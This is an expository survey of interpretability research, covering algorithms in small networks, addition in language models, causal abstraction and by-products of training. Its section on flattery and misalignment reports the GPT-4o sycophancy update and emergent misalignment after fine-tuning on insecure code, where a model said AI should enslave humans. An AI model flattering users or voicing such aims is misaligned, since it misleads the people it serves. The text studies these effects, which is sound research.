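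They tested the accounts by trying to turn them into proofs. They used an account to build an idealised network that followed it exactly, calculated how far the correct answer led in that network, and set an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ. If the correct answer leads by 5 points and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. An account that captures the mechanism should make such a proof faster than testing all 14,400 pairs of shuffles.

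Wu and colleagues' account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time a full test takes. The coset account gave no guarantee for any of them. A failed proof doesn't refute an account, since the limits on the differences may have been too cautious. But several failures led the researchers to networks that did depart from their description, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

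### Three accounts of addition in language models

Nobody trains large language models specifically to add, and they have far more components than these small networks. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that several such models represent numbers below 100 as a helix, which encodes a number's size and its positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. According to the paper, the models combine the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, much as in the Clock, and read the answer from it. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helices by patching, but did not work out exactly how the hidden layers combined them.

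Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They found individual units that respond to simple patterns, such as an answer within a certain range or a number with a certain last digit. Each unit raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. The correct answer gets support from many units at once, so no single unit needs to determine it.

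*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two parallel paths that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to calculate 36 + 59. One estimates that the answer is roughly 92, and the other works out from the digits 6 and 9 that it must end in 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. In general, the rough path needs to be accurate only to within 5, because the exact path determines the last digit.

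The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method also gives 95, so the answer alone could not show that the model had used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, and separately learned to do it. The model's description is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates. The researchers' own account is also limited, because they traced the paths in a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model, though they checked them with interventions on the original.

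Much of the apparent conflict between the three accounts arises because they describe the network at different levels. On a circle that repeats every 10, the digits 6 and 9 are at 216 and 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of the digit 5. The helix could therefore supply the exact path with the last digit, while its size component supplies the rough path. A unit that responds to answers ending in 5 could read this position from the circle, and Nikankin and colleagues would count that unit as a heuristic.

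Researchers still disagree about how general the models' method of addition is. If a model adds helices in the same way for all numbers, changing the helix for one number should change the answer by the right amount whatever the other number is. If it relies on many separate heuristics, the same change should work for some pairs and fail for others. Differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the papers on helices and on heuristics both studied the open models GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku may add in a different way.

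### The argument that a rock computes everything

A more extreme version of this problem appears in Hilary Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988), which argues that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose a machine alternates between states X and Y. A rock's temperature and the positions of its atoms are always changing slightly, so it passes through different physical states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define X as "r₁ or r₃" and Y as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through X, Y, X, Y, as the machine does. With suitable definitions, we could match the rock to any other sequence. If such a match is enough for a system to implement an algorithm, the claim that a brain or a network runs a particular algorithm is uninformative.

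Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an implementation must match the automaton both in what actually happened and in what would have happened if the system had been in a different state or received a different input. Putnam's definitions cover only the states that the rock passed through, so they don't settle these counterfactuals.

This requirement alone didn't defeat the argument. Chalmers showed that a system with a reliable clock and a dial could meet it for any simple automaton without inputs, because the dial supplies enough spare states to label as the automaton's states. He therefore added two conditions. A computation's state must have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, and those physical parts must affect one another as the computation specifies. A physical system can still implement more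 than one computation, but it is extremely unlikely to meet these conditions by accident.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers can test counterfactuals much more easily in a neural network than in a rock. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues adapted the theory of causal abstraction for this purpose. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match its variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part.

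The usual test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. We choose two inputs, a base and a source. We run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has for the source. We then do the same in the network, by copying the activations that supposedly represent that variable, and compare the outputs. The interchange-intervention accuracy is

number of interventions for which the two outputs agree / number of interventions tested

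We can apply the test to the hand-built network for exclusive or, in which hidden unit A means "at least one is true" and hidden unit B means "both are true". With four inputs, there are 16 pairs of base and source for each variable. These are the results for four algorithms, all of which give the right answer to every input:

| Algorithm | Matching parts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate "p or q" and "p and q". Answer 1 if only the first is true. | A for the first, B for the second | 100% |
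| Count the true statements. Answer 1 if the count is one. | A and B together | 100% |
| Check whether p and q are equal. Answer 1 if they are not. | A and B together | 100% |
| Calculate "p without q" and "q without p". Answer 1 if either is true. | A for the first, B for the second | 62.5% |

The last algorithm fails when both statements are false in the base and true in the source. Copying A from the source makes the network's output 1, but "p without q" is false in both cases, so the algorithm's output stays 0. The test therefore separates algorithms that we could not tell apart by their answers alone.

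Three algorithms still have perfect scores. They don't contradict one another, because the states of A and B determine both the count and whether the statements are equal. The first algorithm is more informative because it predicts what happens when we change A or B separately, while the other two match A and B only as a pair.

### Many explanations of one small network

Larger networks leave more room for alternative explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions such as exclusive or. The networks were small enough for them to list and test every candidate explanation. They used two common strategies: finding a circuit (a part of the network that can produce the behaviour by itself) and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for a part of the network that matches it.

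Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have many interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal tests, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

Several algorithms can fit the same network when some of its parts are redundant. Suppose we add a second copy of B, with the same weights, to the hand-built network. We can now delete either copy without changing any answer, so A forms a working circuit with either one. An analyst who stopped after finding the first circuit could correctly explain how the network could produce its answers, but would miss part of what it actually does.

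Some of these alternatives are harmless, like the different descriptions of A and B. Others matter, because two circuits may agree on the inputs the researchers tested and differ on other inputs or after damage. A perfect score therefore shows only that an explanation passes the test, and the analyst still needs to find out which others would pass.

### Why unrestricted mappings prove too much

In the examples so far, a variable corresponds to one or more whole units. Distributed alignment search lets a variable correspond to any direction in activation space, which is more realistic for networks with distributed representations. We could go further and let a variable correspond to any function of the activations, however complicated.

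Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm for the task, which makes the test trivial. The most important assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and that changing a layer's activations can produce any of the possible outputs.

Suppose a layer stores the inputs 3 and 5 as the single number 35, without adding them. The mapping can use a table to translate 35 into "the sum modulo 7 is 1", 46 into "the sum modulo 7 is 3", and so on. A second table can change the sum to 4 by picking an activation that makes the rest of the network output 4. The mapping then passes the test even though the tables did the addition. Putnam's definitions of the rock's states worked in a similar way.

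Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the problem using language models with random weights. These models could not correctly complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Even so, flexible mappings reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% for an algorithm that solves this task.

### Which restrictions help

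The most common solution is to allow only linear mappings, so that each variable corresponds to a fixed set of directions. No linear function of the number 35 could replace the table. The restriction also fits how networks operate, because each unit adds up weighted activations from the previous layer and so can extract a linearly represented variable in one step.

But a network can also use information that it doesn't represent linearly, by decoding it in several steps. The transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand solved its task without representing belief states linearly, so a linear test would have missed whatever it used instead. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss real mechanisms, but allowing unrestricted mappings can lead them to find mechanisms that aren't there. This is the dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title. The test doesn't determine how complicated a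 mapping researchers should allow. Linearity doesn't guarantee a unique answer either, because the count of true statements in the hand-built network is a linear function, A + B.

Chalmers's requirement that variables map to separate parts would rule out mappings that spread every variable over the whole network. The requirement makes sense when separate components do separate jobs, but networks often store several features in the same units. Requiring separate directions instead of separate units avoids that problem, but we would again have to justify assuming linearity.

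Another restriction is to count the mapping as part of the explanation and prefer explanations that are short overall. A complete table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries, whereas the trigonometric algorithm needs only a few frequencies and a rule for combining them. Wu and colleagues apply a similar standard in their proofs when they check whether an explanation saves work compared with testing every input. This standard makes sense if the explanation is meant to make a network easier to understand or predict. It is less reliable as a guide to the network's own steps, because the shortest description may not be the one the network uses, as with the autoencoder that gave red squares their own direction.

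Researchers can also fit the mapping on some inputs and test it on others, since a lookup table with entries for 35 and 46 doesn't help with 52. This test assumes nothing about how networks represent things, but a flexible mapping may pass it by learning the algorithm itself, just as a probe can learn a task. If so, equally flexible mappings fitted to random networks should also do well.

If several explanations still pass the tests, researchers can look for an intervention on which they disagree. For the Clock and the Pizza, they can leave the network with a single circle and give it pairs of numbers from nearly opposite sides. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for certain gaps between the inputs, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the gap. The two networks may still share the abstract algorithm that McCracken and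 colleagues describe, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed account.

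## By-products of training mistaken for design

Researchers can know which algorithm a network runs and still be wrong about why it runs that one. A structure may exist because training favoured it, because it came along with something else that training favoured, or because the developers wanted it. Researchers can easily make the mistake of assuming that a structure has a purpose because it looks orderly or useful. Evolutionary biologists have argued about the same mistake for decades.

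### Spandrels

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) takes its main example from St Mark's Basilica in Venice. The basilica's domes rest on round arches, and where two arches meet at a right angle they leave a tapering triangular space, which the paper calls a spandrel. These spaces are a consequence of putting a dome on round arches, and artists later decorated them with mosaics. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had created the spaces to hold them.

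Gould and Lewontin criticised biologists who divided an organism into separate traits and proposed an advantage for each one. They argued that many traits result from how an organism grows or from changes elsewhere in its body. For example, the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* may have been a side effect of the growth of its head and hind legs. The animal may well have used them for something, but that use would not explain why they were small. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould said that their paper attacked only the idea that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms, not natural selection itself.

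The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in 1995 that an architect could have filled those corners in other ways, so the spandrels were partly a choice. Whether something is a by-product therefore depends on which alternatives were available. Those alternatives are hard to establish for an extinct animal, but researchers can often identify them for a neural network by training it again.

### Evolution and training

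Naomi Saphra's 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in the online magazine The Gradient, applies evolutionary reasoning to neural networks. It gives the example of Europeans who once believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was showing Christian hospitality. Darwin's work on birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests suggested that the host was being tricked. Saphra uses "interpretability creationism" for methods that examine a finished model without considering how it developed. She argues that without that history, it is difficult to distinguish a useful analysis from a pleasing story.

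Saphra acknowledges that gradient descent is not literally evolution. Evolution works through random mutations in a population, whereas gradient descent calculates how to change the weights of a single network. Claims about function are also easier to test in networks than in animals. Biologists must infer what selection favoured in the distant past, but developers write down the loss that training reduces, and they can save the network at every stage and repeat the training with one thing changed.

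The analogy also fails because networks have developers, who may have wanted exactly the behaviour that an analyst finds. This makes interpretation harder than in biology, where researchers can rule out intention from the start because organisms have no designer.

### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

BERT learns by guessing words that its developers have hidden in a text. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. If "nests" is hidden in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". Earlier researchers had found that removing such heads from a trained network did more damage than removing other heads.

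In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) considered this weak evidence that BERT needs the heads to learn grammar. The heads could be left over from an earlier stage, like the human tailbone. Other parts of the network might have adapted to them, so removing them would cause damage even if they no longer did anything useful.

In ordinary training, the specialised heads appeared abruptly, and the network's ability to recognise grammatical sentences improved soon afterwards. To test whether the ability depended on the heads, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

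loss = prediction error + λ × (attention between grammatically connected words)

A positive λ discourages the pattern and a negative λ encourages it. The researchers trained three networks for each setting and compared them after 100,000 steps:

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Language tasks after further training | Recognising the grammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
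| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The last column gives the share of sentence pairs in which the network preferred the grammatical version, so guessing would score 0.5. Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training reduced this score from 0.74 to 0.67. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, but the network without it still scored well above chance. They acknowledge that this network eventually found other ways to represent some grammar.

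Part of the damage may also occur simply because the penalty discourages attention to some of the most informative words in a sentence, which could hurt performance even if specialised heads had no special role. Penalising attention to equally informative words with no direct grammatical connection would be a useful control.

Syntactic attention is useful, but encouraging it throughout training made the network much worse at predicting words. Suppressing it for the first 3,000 steps slightly improved prediction, though this advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn simple strategies first, and that these compete with other useful ones. If so, syntactic attention has a function, but its usual timing is a by-product of this preference for simplicity.

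The timing of the suppression also mattered. At around 6,000 steps, the suppressed networks began to improve quickly by some other strategy. Networks did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty during this change. After prolonged suppression, the usual burst of syntactic attention never occurred. An analyst could not have learned this from the finished networks alone.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

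An orderly output can also lead people to assume there is an equally orderly mechanism behind it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing their favourites. A small network generated each image by turning every pixel's coordinates into a colour. An evolutionary algorithm mutated the chosen networks and occasionally added units. One lineage produced an image of a nearly symmetrical skull.

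Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent layered one, gave a copy random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The two skulls look identical. In the evolved network, the hidden units show symmetrical patterns from an early layer, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patterns, with no symmetry before the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing any weight in the trained network only distorts the picture.

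A simpler function shows how this can happen. Suppose two networks calculate the absolute value of x with the hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). One adds the units and multiplies the sum by a single weight, while the other gives each unit its own weight. If all the weights are 1, both networks output 2 for x = 2 and x = −2. Raising the shared weight to 1.5 changes both outputs to 3, but raising one of the separate weights to 1.5 changes only one output, which breaks the symmetry.

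Kumar and colleagues call the disorder in the trained network a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network represents one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. They suggest that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, even in large language models, and that these may limit how well models generalise and learn.

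The experiment clearly shows that a network can produce a symmetrical output without an internal rule for symmetry. It is much weaker evidence about gradient descent in general, because Kumar and colleagues analysed only a few pictures and the two skull networks differed in more than their training algorithm. The evolved network had grown step by step while people selected images they liked, whereas the trained network had a fixed target from the start. Kumar and colleagues note that the same evolutionary algorithm also produced bloated networks when its only goal was to copy a given picture, so the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

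Later experiments found less of a divide. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) obtained partly orderly networks by gradient descent when they chose a suitable depth and removed duplicate units. They tested how often the picture remained recognisable after a change to one weight. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero, so the arrangement of the connections mattered more than their number. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the images. Its skull network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but it did not neatly separate features such as the mouth and eyes.

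In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) got more regular internal patterns from gradient descent by rewarding a network when a second network could easily compress its activations. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained this way typically generalised in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks on one part of a picture or function and checked whether they retained the rest. Orderly networks forgot substantially less, provided the new patterns suited their organisation. These results suggest that internal order matters in practice, though both papers share authors with the original paper and neither tested large language models.

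The original paper's evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. Kumar and colleagues regard this as clear evidence of separate internal methods for adding different objects. But a single unreliable method could also produce this pattern if it failed more often on some inputs than on others. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues point out that its correct answers do not show whether its internal organisation had improved.

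### Flattery and misalignment

By-products of training can also affect how a model treats people. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

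Some critics suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose, to keep people using it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke called sycophancy the first "dark pattern" of language models, a term for designs that manipulate users. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company had an obvious interest in calling the behaviour a mistake. The risk was foreseeable, because Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had reported in 2023 that people sometimes preferred flattering answers to correct ones.

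Training probably reinforced flattery because it earned higher ratings. If OpenAI's account is right, the company intended to please users but not to flatter them, so the behaviour is emergent relative to its goals. A company that wanted flattery could have used the same ratings and obtained the same network, so the weights cannot show whether OpenAI intended it, though internal messages from before the release might.

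In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% of the time on a broader set they had fixed in advance. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

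Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of code, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone was not the cause. The cause was probably the assistant's apparent bad faith in the original examples.

Later work supports this explanation. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after similar training, and found a direction they called a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's activations reduced them. The model had apparently learned from its original training text to imitate such characters, and training on the insecure code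 made it more likely to do so.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why models trained on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, can become broadly misaligned. They could train a model to give bad medical advice without this effect, but only by penalising changes to its behaviour on other subjects. The broadly misaligned solution was more stable and needed smaller changes to the weights. Broad misalignment therefore seems to be a by-product of the easiest way to learn the narrow task. Someone who examined the finished model without knowing its history might instead conclude that a developer had given it malicious goals.

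### Evidence for function, by-product and intention

Claims about why a network has a structure need different evidence from claims about what the structure does now:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The network uses the structure | Changing it in the finished network changes the output in the predicted way |
| Training favoured the structure because of its effect | It appears when that effect reduces the loss and stops appearing when the benefit is gone, or preventing it during training makes the network worse at the task |
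| The structure is a by-product | It appears and disappears together with something else that training favours, and preventing it alone does not make the network worse at the task |
| The developers intended it | Specifications, reward definitions or messages from before anyone observed it |

A network that lacks a structure may compensate by using another method, as BERT partly did. The structure may therefore have had a function in the original network even if a network without it performs well. Researchers should check whether something else now performs that function before they call the structure a by-product.

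Records of what developers intended can also mislead, because developers may describe a behaviour as planned after it proves popular, or as a mistake after it causes a scandal. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying networks in which an objective has been planted, since the intention is known in advance.

### A global workspace in language models

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) made a much larger claim about unplanned structure, comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a theory of human consciousness. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that the brain contains many specialised processors that mostly work separately, and that we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them.

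Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal states that the model was ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to obtain a matrix J for each layer. The lens then turns an activation **h** into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

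lens(**h**) = softmax(W × norm(J**h**))

Here W is the model's own matrix for turning its final activations into token scores, "norm" rescales the activations, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because a state may lead to a word in one context without generally making the model more likely to say it. The researchers call the combinations of a few such word directions the J-space.

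The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer, but it had wider effects than the method required. While the model wrote an unrelated sentence and silently calculated 3² − 2, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model named the language as French and the country's old currency as the franc, but it continued the passage in Spanish. With the J-space largely suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and, Anthropic reports, could recall simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

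Some of the resemblance to a workspace comes from the method. The lens selects directions that affect the model's output across many texts, so we should expect them to be reportable and to influence a variety of answers. The same directions also carry the steps of silent reasoning, and changing them leaves routine writing intact. The method does not guarantee either finding, so these are better evidence for a division between flexible and automatic processing.

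Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. Information enters the human workspace through "ignition", a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity, which nobody had fully demonstrated in the model. Later analyses found that the J-space quickly settled on a single interpretation of ambiguous inputs, which is at least similar to ignition. The J-space also holds about 25 active concepts, compared with three or four items in human working memory, though many of the 25 overlap.

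Another difference is that the brain keeps information in its workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues accept this and do not claim to have found the complete architecture that the theory describes. In the same collection of commentaries, Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open model, so those findings do not seem to be specific to Claude.

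In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel objects to tracking consciousness through what a model can verbalise, and calls the J-space unfalsifiable as a measure of it. This is a serious objection to any claim that the model has experiences, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question. It applies more directly to Dehaene and Naccache, who hold that to be conscious of something is for it to enter the workspace. The experiments on reasoning and report do not depend on that view.

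Dehaene and Naccache also believe that the J-space developed because it is useful for flexible planning. They point out that the architecture did not separate a workspace from other processing, and that training did not explicitly encourage one. The developers therefore probably did not intend the structure, but it could still be a by-product. Every layer of a transformer already reads from and writes to the same residual stream, which may make a shared format likely whether or not it helps with planning.

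Anthropic's researchers have since found a use for the J-space. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it. Removing the concepts related to those principles from the J-space largely reversed the improvement. Like the mosaics in St Mark's, this use came after the structure, so it cannot explain why the structure formed. A better test would be to discourage the J-space throughout training, as Chen and colleagues did with syntactic attention. Researchers could then check whether the model still learned to reason flexibly and, if so, whether another shared format had replaced the J-space.

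## Tests on networks whose internal design is known

Nobody designed a global workspace into Claude, so researchers can't check the claim that it has one against a known design. But they can test their methods on systems that people did design, where they know the right answer in advance. These tests show whether a method finds the right structure, while tests on random networks only show whether it finds structure that training did not put there.

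A method that passes such a test may still fail on an ordinary trained network, which may be larger, messier or organised in ways no designer would choose. Failure isn't conclusive either, because the method might depend on a property of trained networks that the designed system lacks. But anyone who relies on a method that fails on a simple system should be able to explain why it would do better on a complicated one.

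### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its roughly 3,500 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every one. They treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

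Engineers know how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and changes the numbers in small stores called registers, often by sending them through an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful analysis would have recovered at least part of this hierarchy.

Jonas and Kording first damaged one transistor at a time, by fixing it in the "on" state, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame:

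| Effect of the damage | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

The 186 transistors do not specialise in a single game, because the rules of the games are in the programs, not in the processor. Suppose, for example, that one game adds 1 and 2, and another adds 1 and 3. In binary, 01 + 10 = 11 requires no carrying, but 01 + 11 = 100 does. Damaging the part of the adder that carries would stop only the second game, although that part would do the same job in any program that needed it.

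The researchers also measured how each transistor's rate of switching on varied with the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown as examples was directly related to it. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, which suggested that they worked independently. But a model that assumed independence was very bad at predicting how often many transistors would switch on together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often treat it as evidence about how neurons interact. It is weak evidence, because the chip produces the same combination with very simple interactions.

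Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six components. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are part of the design, but identifying them doesn't explain how the chip processes information. They were also easier to find because Jonas and Kording chose the number of components that gave the most interpretable results, and compared the components with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

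The researchers had a complete record of the chip's activity, so more data would not have solved the problem. They never isolated a single operation in their experiments or looked for a hierarchy in their analysis. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been running code that repeated one calculation, or if the researchers had known to look for adders.

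People who study neural networks are in a better position because they can choose the networks' inputs and swap activations between runs. But the lesion results suggest that ablation can still mislead them. Removing an attention head may ruin a model's performance on a task because the head does something that many tasks require.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

A microprocessor is very different from a neural network. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) created a closer test case by writing a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, with no training. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to a transformer's MLP and attention layers.

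This program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line gives every "x" a 1 and every other token a 0. For each position, the second selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the 1s and 0s over the selected positions.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
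|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It translates each operation into its own block of weights and assigns the blocks to layers, so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on. It then gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and writes out the weight matrices.

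For this program, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The first MLP calculates is_x, and the second attention layer calculates frac_prevs. That layer averages over the selected tokens by giving each of them a score of 100 and every other token a score of 0. Softmax makes each token's weight proportional to e^score, so at position 2 the first two tokens each get a weight of almost exactly 1/2 and the later tokens get almost none.

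Knowing the design shows what a method can and can't detect. After the first MLP, the input dimension for "x" and the variable is_x both encode whether a token is "x". A probe would be perfectly accurate on either, but later layers use only is_x. Changing is_x from 1 to 0 at position 4 lowers the answer there from 1/2 to 1/4, while changing the input dimension at this stage has no effect.

Compiled networks are unusually easy to read because every variable has its own dimensions. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress the residual stream while leaving the layers' own weights fixed. The example network worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8, it had dropped the unneeded tokens, such as "a", and stored some of the position codes in overlapping directions.

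Compression can also change the design. A compressed network for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original network gave each target position its own dimension, so it might represent third place as (0, 0, 1, 0), while the compressed network seemed to use a single number. Even a small amount of training, which penalised differences from the original activations, made the program an inaccurate description of the network. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

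### Training a network to hold a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained a more realistic network to implement a known circuit. They matched each part of the circuit to a component of a new transformer, then trained the transformer to pass interchange interventions, the usual test for causal abstraction.

This goal alone does not stop other components from taking part in the calculation. Suppose we want a network to calculate 3x + 2 and we match component A to the value 3x. Components B and C have no assigned role, but B holds x, C holds −x, and the output is A + B + C + 2. B and C cancel out, so the answers are always right and copying A between inputs works as intended. But if we run the network on x = 1 and copy in B's value from x = 5, the output is 3 + 5 − 1 + 2 = 9 instead of 5.

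Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for this kind of interference:

loss = error after changing a matched component + λ × (error after changing an unmatched component) + ordinary error

The first error measures how far the network's output is from the circuit's after the same change, and the second measures how far it is from the original correct answer. Some unmatched components had large effects on the output without the second error term, but almost none with it.

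Of the 86 networks in the collection, one contains a simplified version of a circuit previously described in GPT-2, and the other 85 contain circuits from compiled programs. In the example Gupta and colleagues present, the weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than those of a compiled one.

The known circuits may still be incomplete. Replacing an unmatched component's activation with its average changed almost nothing, but replacing it with zero sometimes had a large effect. In one network, zeroing the median unmatched component changed 75% of the answers. Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, which could explain the large effects. Another possible explanation is that some unmatched components add the same amount to every answer. Such a component can pass the strict training test because its value never differs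 between inputs, but removing it would still shift every answer. It belongs to the circuit only if the circuit is supposed to explain the answers themselves, rather than just the differences between them.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare five methods that search for circuits automatically. A method called ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection that can be cut with little effect. It did significantly better than three of the others, including subnetwork probing, which trains a mask to select the important components. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier tests, which mostly relied on circuits worked out by hand, had not shown a clear difference between these two methods.

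The remaining method, a refined form of edge attribution patching, uses the network's gradients to estimate the effect of removing each connection. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between it and ACDC and concluded that it was equally good, but 16 networks are too few to establish that. They noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained each network until it passed every test. Small gradients could have put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, in which case the ranking partly reflects how the researchers planted the circuits.

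### The search for a hidden objective

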